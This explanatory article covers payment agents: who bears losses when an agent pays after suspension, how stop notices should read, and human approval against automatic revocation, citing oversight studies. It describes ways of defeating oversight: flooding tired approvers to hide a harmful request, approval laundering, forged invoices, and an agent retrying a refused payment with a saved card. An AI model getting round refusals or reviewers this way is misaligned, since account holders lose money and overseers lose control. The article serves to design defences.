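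Six months of logs wouldn't be enough for payment disputes. PSD2 gives account holders up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment, and the April 2026 text extends this to 18. If an account holder denies authorising a payment, the provider must prove that they did, and under the new text correct authentication may not be enough. A provider that deleted an agent's log after six months could therefore lose a dispute in the tenth month for lack of evidence. Providers should keep the records of each payment for as long as the customer can complain, but delete unrelated emails and web pages sooner because the GDPR limits storage.

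### A payment that gets through after the stop

Suppose Dana, an American, lets an agent pay from her checking account. At 10:00 on Tuesday, the platform's trigger suspends the agent. The platform emails Dana but doesn't tell her bank, and a helper agent still has a working token. At 14:00, the helper sends $800 to a seller Dana has never heard of, and nothing arrives.

Dana probably bears the loss at first. Under Regulation E, which governs electronic transfers from American consumers' accounts, a customer who gives someone access to an account is responsible for that person's transfers, even those that exceed the customer's instructions. That responsibility ends only when the customer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. The platform's decision to suspend the agent doesn't count as notice to the bank.

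| Before 14:00 | Who probably bears the $800 at first |
|---|---|
| Nobody told the bank | Dana |
| Dana told the bank at noon | The bank |
| The platform told the bank at noon on Dana's behalf | Probably the bank |
| A thief copied the token and made the payment | The bank, except perhaps for the first $50 if Dana reports it promptly |

Regulation E was written with people in mind, such as a relative who borrows a bank card. With an AI agent, the "person" who received access is presumably the company that runs it. If a different company runs the helper, Dana could argue that she never gave that company access, but the outcome is uncertain.

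Dana can also claim the $800 from the platform, which knew something was wrong and left a token working. She would have to rely on the platform's terms or general legal principles. Goodwin advises platforms to make sure that revoking an agent's authority takes effect before the next transaction, which this platform failed to do.

The result could differ with another kind of payment. If the helper had used Dana's credit card, she could dispute the charge because nothing arrived, and in practice the seller would bear the loss. A bank transfer from a business's account could bind the business even if it had not authorised the transfer, provided the bank had followed a commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith.

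#### The same problem in the EU

EU law is more favourable to the account holder if the payment was unauthorised. In the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-70/25* (2026), a customer of a Polish bank had entered her login details on a fake website, and a thief took about €700. The bank refused a refund because it considered her grossly negligent. The Court ruled on October 15 that a bank must still refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The bank can then try to recover the money, but it has to prove the gross negligence. It may withhold the refund only if it reasonably suspects the customer of fraud and reports this to the authorities.

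The new regulation would partly reverse this. Under the April 2026 text, a provider with objectively justified reasons to suspect gross negligence could take up to 15 business days to refund the money or explain its refusal. An account holder who had given an agent a banking password might then wait three weeks for an answer.

For agents, the harder question is often whether a payment was unauthorised at all. Under the April 2026 text, a payment is unauthorised if a third party initiated or modified it without the customer's consent. If the payment in the flour case had gone through, the owner could have argued that the sender of the forged email had modified it. The bank could have replied that the bakery's own agent sent the order, as a human bookkeeper might have done after reading the same email. The mandate named no account, so it wouldn't have settled the dispute.

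Once the account holder reports a theft, EU law requires the provider to prevent any further use of the payment instrument, and the provider generally bears later unauthorised losses. If the provider is slow to stop a fast agent, those losses could reach thousands of dollars within minutes. An account holder who receives a stop notice should therefore report any unfamiliar payment at once, even though the agent has already stopped.

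### Who pays for a false alarm

The account holder bears most of the harm from a false alarm. PSD2 doesn't set compensation for a wrongful block, so a claim must rest on the contract or national law. Britain's hold rule covers charges and interest, which may be a small part of the harm. If a bank delays a bakery's £2,400 payment for flour by four days, interest at 12% a year comes to about £3, but the bakery could run out of flour and lose several days' sales.

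American consumers have a somewhat better basis for a claim. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the statute behind Regulation E, makes a bank liable for damages if it fails to make a properly instructed transfer according to the account's terms. But those terms often let the bank refuse payments it considers suspicious, which would defeat many claims.

A provider may have to refund a fraud it missed but usually pays little for a false alarm, so it has a financial reason to stop agents too readily. Even modest compensation could change this. At the invented provider, a wrongful stop lasts about 8.5 hours with four reviewers and about 1.6 hours with five. If the provider paid account holders $10 for each hour of a wrongful stop, then with 36 false alarms a day the fifth reviewer would save it about $2,500 a day, which is probably much more than the reviewer's pay.

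### Promises from card companies and banks

Card networks impose their own duties on agent platforms. According to Goodwin, Visa requires companies that provide agentic payments to register with it, verify the user's instructions, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep transaction records. A platform that complies is likely to avoid fines from the network, but its users can still sue it for breaking its contract or exceeding their instructions.

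American Express goes further with its planned protection for incorrect AI purchases. According to ABC Money, the cardholder must have authorised a registered agent, the agent must have sent American Express the cardholder's authenticated instructions, and the cardholder must first have tried to return the purchase where possible. American Express says on its own page that it will offer the protection "in the future", although Kiplinger, the personal-finance magazine, reports that it already does. The company hasn't published the full terms either, so cardholders shouldn't rely on the protection yet. It also wouldn't help someone who missed a purchase because of a false alarm.

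ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published principles for agentic commerce on September 22, 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026), the banks want customers to have choice and control over how they pay, and complain that liability is unclear and that dispute procedures leave out some of the companies involved. Goodwin considers liability between American customers and their banks largely settled. The two views are compatible because the main gap in liability is between the customer and the platform. The banks have an interest in closing that gap, since customers who can't recover money from a platform are likely to ask their bank for it.

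### What a stop notice should say

In the flour case, the payment provider could send the bakery's owner this message:

> At 10:41 today, we stopped your purchasing agent from making payments after it tried to send $2,400 to Easton Flour, at an account ending in 4408 that it had never paid before. We refused that payment. You can still pay with your card yourself, and your existing subscriptions will continue. Please call Easton on a number you already have, not one from a recent email, and tell us in this app whether the account is theirs. If you see any other payment you don't recognise, report it now. One of our staff will review the stop and tell you the result by 12:30. To speak to someone, send us more information or challenge the stop, tap "Contact us" or call the number on your card. If you disagree with the result, we will tell you how to complain to an independent body.

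The message to the account holder names the payment and the account, because "unusual activity" would leave them guessing and the new EU text would require specific reasons. It doesn't need to reveal the $2,000 threshold in rule 7, because that would show a fraudster how to avoid the rule. The provider should send the message through a channel the agent can't use, such as the provider's app or a phone call, and list any open orders the account holder can still cancel.

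After the review, the owner should get a second message explaining what the reviewer found, whether the agent can pay again and under what limits, and whether the provider has corrected the score. If the agent still can't pay, the message should include what the owner can do to restore its permissions, such as signing a new mandate with the right account number.

A platform that sends such a notice also needs to say whether it has told the bank. If it hasn't, it should ask the account holder to call the bank immediately and say that the agent no longer has permission to pay. That call would probably have saved Dana $800.

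## Compared with human approval before payment

The main alternative to an automatic stop is to have a person approve payments before the money moves, as Muse and ChatGPT Wallet both required at launch. A builder can place the human decision at four points:

- With approval of every payment, the agent proposes a payment and waits for the account holder to agree.
- With approval above a limit, the agent makes small payments alone and waits for the account holder's decision on larger ones.
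- With live monitoring, the agent pays alone while a person watches and can stop it at any moment.
- With an automatic stop, the agent pays alone until the trigger fires, and a reviewer then decides whether it may continue.

| | Approval of every payment | Approval above a limit | Live monitoring | Automatic stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss before anyone intervenes | None, if the approver notices | Wrong payments below the limit | Whatever goes out before the watcher reacts | Whatever goes out before the stop takes effect |
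| Human time | Grows with the number of payments | Grows with the number of large payments | As long as the agents run | Grows with the number of stops |
| Delay to sound payments | All of them wait | Large ones wait | None | Only wrongly stopped agents wait |
| If the person is absent | Nothing goes out | Small payments continue | A faulty agent keeps paying | Stopped agents stay stopped, including sound ones |
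| If the person is inattentive | Wrong payments go out with approval on record | The same, for large payments | A faulty agent keeps paying | A faulty agent may get its permission back |

### The same fleet under each design

The invented provider's 10,000 agents make 360,000 payments a day. If each approval takes 30 seconds, approving them all takes 3,000 hours a day. Reviewing the 40 automatic stops takes 30 hours. Each account holder would spend 18 minutes a day on approvals, or about 110 hours a year. The provider has to pay its reviewers but not its account holders, so approval of every payment can look cheaper to the provider even though it takes a hundred times as long.

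Without any safeguard, the day's five faulty agents would make 277 wrong payments, worth $27,700. Four of them would make 68 each, 18 before the trigger would have fired and 50 that a stop would have prevented. The fifth would make five payments and disappear. Approvers who never made a mistake would prevent the whole loss, but they would save only about $9 for each hour they spent.

An automatic stop lets $7,700 through: $1,800 from each of the four agents it catches and $500 from the one it misses. Its 36 false alarms cost account holders another $14,400 if each wrongful stop lasts four hours. Approving every payment therefore protects more money, but it takes more time than most account holders would accept.

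Approval also delays legitimate payments. An agent that pays around the clock makes 12 of its 36 daily payments during an eight-hour night. If the account holder is asleep, those payments wait four hours on average. Across the fleet, that delays 120,000 payments every night, while false alarms under automatic revocation delay about 216 payments a day.

Requiring approval only for payments above a limit removes most of this burden. If 1% of the fleet's payments exceed the limit and account holders spend two minutes on each, the 3,600 approvals take 120 hours a day, or 43 seconds for the average account holder. A thief can get around the limit by splitting one payment of $2,000 into five of $400, so the limit also has to cover running totals, such as everything the agent pays one recipient in a week.

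Live monitoring suits a single short task, such as watching an agent book a trip. At the invented provider, people would have to check 250 payments a minute. Spending five seconds on each would take 21 people on duty day and night.

People who oversee agents also miss things. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research in which people rarely noticed that someone was using a compromised agent to deceive them. In another study it cites, overseeing agents helped people avoid manipulative interfaces but narrowed their attention and added to their mental load. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that oversight can become more work than people can handle before they manage to intervene.

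### Does approval mean attention?

The experiment closest to payments suggests that approvers miss many actions that exceed an agent's instructions, even when they have few actions to review. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through a day of email and travel. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its instructions. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. About a third approved $12 travel insurance, and about a third approved a $25 lounge pass, although their instructions called for neither. They spent roughly eight seconds on each decision, so the 30 seconds in the fleet example is a generous estimate.

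A second group received only ten requests because an AI model had screened the actions first. The model sent all seven unrequested actions to participants for review, and they still approved 46% of them. Fewer requests didn't lead to better decisions, at least at these small numbers. The result also shows that detecting every unrequested action achieves little if the person reviewing them tends to approve requests.

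A third group could set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. For spending money, 31 of the 35 participants chose "ask". When the agent asked, they approved 61% of the insurance requests and 61% of the lounge pass requests. Participants in all three groups reported feeling a high level of control, so a provider can't use that feeling as evidence that its approvals work. Yan's participants weren't spending their own money, and people may well be more careful when they are.

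#### The evidence from Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

The approval rate can be high even when people read every request, because most requests concern harmless commands. At the hypothetical provider, approvers who made no mistakes would still accept 99.9% of payments. To measure attention, someone has to plant a request that should be refused.

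Anthropic tested human approval through a research company with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a model that checks each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands.

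These rates make it possible to compare inattentive approval with the trigger's detection delay. Suppose an account holder refuses each wrong payment with probability *q* and shuts the agent off after the first refusal. On average, (1 − *q*)/*q* wrong payments go out before that:

| Share of wrong payments refused | Wrong payments before the first refusal | Loss at $100 each | Chance of catching a five-payment theft |
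|---|---|---|---|
| 59.6% (Yan, every action approved) | 0.7 | $68 | 99% |
| 13.6% (Anthropic, all testers) | 6.4 | $635 | 52% |
| 5% (Anthropic, after 50 requests) | 19 | $1,900 | 23% |

The trigger revokes permissions only after about 18 payments, so even a rather careless human approver would stop a faulty agent sooner. Approval loses this advantage only when the approver refuses about 5% or fewer of the agent's payments.

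But the table's figures hold only if each wrong payment gives the account holder a fresh chance to notice. Someone who has accepted a forged invoice once will probably accept the next one from the same sender. If 13.6% of account holders always recognise the fraud and the rest never do, a fault that lasts 68 payments costs about $5,900 on average. At Yan's rate of 59.6%, it costs about $2,700. The automatic stop limits the loss from the same fault to $1,800.

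The choice between the two designs therefore depends heavily on whether approvers repeat their mistakes. Neither experiment tested this, because each of Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command and Yan's participants saw each unrequested action only once.

#### What people do as they gain experience

Experienced users require approval less often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. Monitoring can work when a programmer can undo a change, but interrupting an agent doesn't reverse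 a completed transfer.

Tiredness could explain part of the same pattern. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with how agents handled files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent approve its own actions, in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do, and some involved both. A payment app shouldn't assume that a user who quickly approves 50 payments wants to stop being asked.

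An attacker can exploit tired approvers. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable after a certain number of requests. Sending every action to this reviewer let more dangerous ones through than sending only some, and an attacker could hide one harmful action behind many harmless requests. Turan didn't test any people, so the result depends on the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. Turan excludes bank fraud from the argument because companies eventually learn which transactions were fraudulent and can measure whether people or software judge better. Measuring this is good advice for a payment provider, but many account holders will have to decide before such measurements exist.

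#### A stop after repeated refusals

Claude Code's automatic mode has a rule much like an automatic stop. When a classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to finish the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions, or ends the program if no user is present.

A payment provider could refuse single payments in the same way and stop the agent only after several refusals. Each false alarm would then do much less harm, but the count of 20 would need a time limit, because a purchasing agent may run for months, while a coding agent's count restarts when its session ends. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. At that rate, an agent doing nothing wrong would collect 20 refusals in about 5,000 payments. That would take 139 days at 36 payments a day, or five hours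 at 1,000 payments an hour.

An agent's search for a way around a refusal is also riskier when money is involved. If the provider refuses a payment to an unfamiliar account, the agent might try to pay the same account with a card saved in its browser. The provider should count any such attempt it can see as strong evidence for triggering revocation.

#### How far coding resembles paying

Account holders may do better than the coding figures suggest. A request to pay $2,400 to Easton Flour is easier to understand than a line of code, and most people receive far fewer payment requests than programmers receive permission requests. Account holders also have their own money at stake, whereas Anthropic's testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it published the experiment to explain why it was replacing manual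 approval with its own classifier.

However, the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while a fraudster tries to make a payment look normal. In the flour case, the only warning was in an email that the approval screen wouldn't show. Mistakes with money are also harder to undo. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its API were irreversible. It also warns that many of its findings from Claude Code may not apply outside coding.

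The coding evidence is enough to show that a recorded approval doesn't prove someone checked. But a provider can't use it to estimate what share of wrong payments its own customers would refuse.

Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed but only 3% of its individual requests. They may have rejected many plans for being poor rather than dangerous, but they at least seem to have read them. Asking for approval of a whole plan may therefore be useful for payments too. An agent that books a trip could show the flight, hotel and car on one screen and ask once, instead of sending three requests over an hour.

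### When one payment is the whole loss

Suppose a construction firm's agent pays two invoices a week, each for $50,000, by instant bank transfer. A trigger that needs 18 payments would take nine weeks to fire, and the firm would have lost $900,000 by then. Even a fault that ended after one payment would cost more than all the faults at the invented provider on an average day. If someone spent five minutes checking each invoice before payment, the checks would take ten minutes a week.

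A builder can work out where approval begins to pay. Let *r* be the probability that a payment is wrong, *q* the probability that the approver refuses a wrong one, *V* the amount the account holder couldn't recover, and *c* the cost of asking, including any harm from the delay. Asking is worthwhile when:

*r* × *q* × *V* > *c*

At the invented provider, 277 of 360,000 payments would be wrong, so *r* is 0.077%. Suppose approvers refuse half of the wrong payments, and 30 seconds of their time is worth 50 cents. Asking for approval of a $100 payment then costs 50 cents and saves about 4 cents on average. The cost equals the average saving when the payment is about $1,300. For the $50,000 transfer, asking saves about $19 on average, while a five-minute check costs $5.

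The recipient matters as much as the amount. In the earlier example, faulty agents made half of their payments to new recipients, compared with a tenth for sound agents. This raises *r* to 0.38% for a new recipient and lowers it to 0.043% for a familiar one. Approval is then worth its cost for payments above about $260 to new recipients and about $2,300 to familiar ones. If approvers are inattentive and refuse only 13.6% of wrong payments, these thresholds rise to about $960 and $8,600.

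The formula uses the amount the account holder can't recover, so it favours human approval more strongly for a transfer than for a card purchase of the same size. A $3,000 laptop that the shop will take back for a $50 fee puts only $50 at risk. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that software makers could show in each request whether the user can reverse the action. A payment request could show "you can cancel until 6 pm" or "nobody can reverse this transfer".

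Some revocation rules can also stop a payment before any money moves, as human approval does. In the flour case, Rule 7 blocks a first payment above $2,000 to an unfamiliar account, so it prevents the loss just as an attentive approver would. But it also suspends the agent's other payments. If the account holder can settle the question within a minute, asking about that one payment does less damage than suspending them all.

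### The case for each side

Prior approval can prevent the first loss, which is the best argument for it. It is also the only one of the four designs in which the account holder, who knows what they want, is consulted before every purchase. A trigger can't detect that the account holder would have preferred the cheaper hotel, and the detectors discussed earlier caught almost none of the sellers who overcharged. Approval also records consent to an exact purchase, which helps settle disputes.

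That record can also hurt the account holder, because if they approve a fraudulent payment after a three-second glance, the provider has evidence that they authorised it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* also cites work on "approval laundering", in which the action that runs differs from the one the user approved. The payment provider, not the agent, should therefore supply the amount and recipient on the approval screen and refuse any payment that doesn't match them.

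Supporters of automatic stops can point out that software checks payments at any hour and at any speed. An agent that buys data in a fraction of a second can't wait for a person, and a human check costing 50 cents would cost about twice as much as the average x402 payment. A person reviewing the agent's log after an automatic stop also has 45 minutes, the full log and a series of payments that look suspicious together, compared with the 30 seconds and single payment an approver has.

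Reviewers may not use the time saved well. Their review also comes too late to stop the payments that trigger the revocation, and a patient thief may never trigger it. Automatic revocation is hard to defend as the only safeguard for irreversible payments.

### What payment firms chose in 2026

JPMorgan Chase took one of the strictest positions. In October, it confirmed that it blocks outside agents from operating retail customers' accounts. Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts* reports that agents can still read some data but can't send money or pay bills. Jamie Dimon, the bank's chief executive, said letting in any outside agent would be too risky for clients and the bank.

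According to PYMNTS, The Wall Street Journal reported on November 13 that a separate JPMorgan block stops agents from shopping with credit card numbers that customers have given them. Agents can still pay with Stripe's one-time virtual cards, though merchants say these count as commercial cards and cost more to accept.

The card-number block is a sensible way to limit losses, because a stolen card number can work at many shops until the bank replaces it. Whether a person must approve the payment first depends on the wallet that issues the one-time card, not on the block.

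JPMorgan may also have commercial reasons to keep agents out of accounts. The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026) notes that bank shares came under pressure because agents might help customers move money to accounts that pay more interest.

Other banks treat cards differently from deposits. Agents already use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup when customers allow it. For money in bank accounts, IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* reports that Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said the bank was working with AI companies to make sure that a human authorises every withdrawal. This fits the fact that customers can usually dispute a card purchase more easily than they can recall a transfer.

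The brokerage Charles Schwab is developing controlled connections for customers' AI tools but restricting riskier actions such as moving money. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* says there are no confirmed reports of customers losing money through the activity that alarmed the banks. These restrictions are mostly a precaution and don't show that approval before payment works better than automatic revocation.

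Shopping services chose to require approval either for every purchase or only for those above a limit, which Walmart's customers can set themselves. ConsumerAffairs advises shoppers to require approval before every purchase where the settings allow it, and to set firm spending limits. Rubail Birwadker, Visa's head of growth, said on a PYMNTS podcast that human involvement wouldn't disappear soon. Birwadker expects greater autonomy to require continuous checks on agents' behaviour, which is closer to revocation triggered by a score than to a single approval at checkout.

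### Using approval and automatic stops together

A provider doesn't have to choose one design for every payment. The invented provider could divide payments like this:

| Payment | Control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the mandate | Automatic refusal | Software can compare it with the mandate without asking anyone |
| A few cents, for data or services | Small prepaid balance and automatic stop | A person's glance costs more than the payment |
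| Up to $260 to a new recipient, or $2,300 to a familiar one | Spending caps and automatic stop | Asking costs more than it saves |
| Above those amounts | Account holder's approval, with the automatic stop still running | One wrong payment costs enough to justify the interruption |
| To a supplier whose bank details have changed | Approval after a call to a number already on file | The approver can't judge a new account number by looking at it |
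| Large transfers that nobody can reverse | Approval by two people, or a delay before sending | A single inattentive approver could lose the whole amount |

The dollar limits come from the invented fleet, so a real provider would have to calculate its own, and it should apply them to running totals as well. If 1% of payments need approval at two minutes each, the fleet requires 120 hours of account holders' time and 30 hours of reviewers' time a day, a twentieth of the time needed to approve every payment.

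The two controls should exchange information. When an account holder refuses a payment as wrong, the provider should stop the agent at once, because a refusal from the person who gave the instructions is better evidence than an unusual pattern. The provider should give an approval less weight. It can treat the approved account number as known, but it shouldn't reset the trigger's running total, or a thief could clear the evidence by getting the account holder to approve one payment carelessly.

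The provider should also limit the number of requests, for example to five a day. If an agent needs more, the extra payments wait while the provider checks whether something is wrong. This protects account holders from an attacker who tries to wear them down with harmless requests. A firm with 20 large invoices to pay can approve them together from a list.

If nobody answers an approval request, it should expire without a payment. The agent can still make small purchases while it waits, so its work doesn't all stop when the account holder is on a long flight. But once the trigger has fired, the agent shouldn't be able to regain its payment permissions by asking the account holder for approval.

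Firms with many approvals can take further precautions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that the person overseeing an agent shouldn't benefit from the output they approve, so an employee who wants a purchase shouldn't authorise it. It also suggests planting known errors. With a firm's agreement, the provider could occasionally show approvers a false invoice that can't lead to a payment, much as it tests reviewers. If they approve most of the false invoices, the provider should send them fewer requests, require a second approver for large transfers and lower the agent's spending cap.
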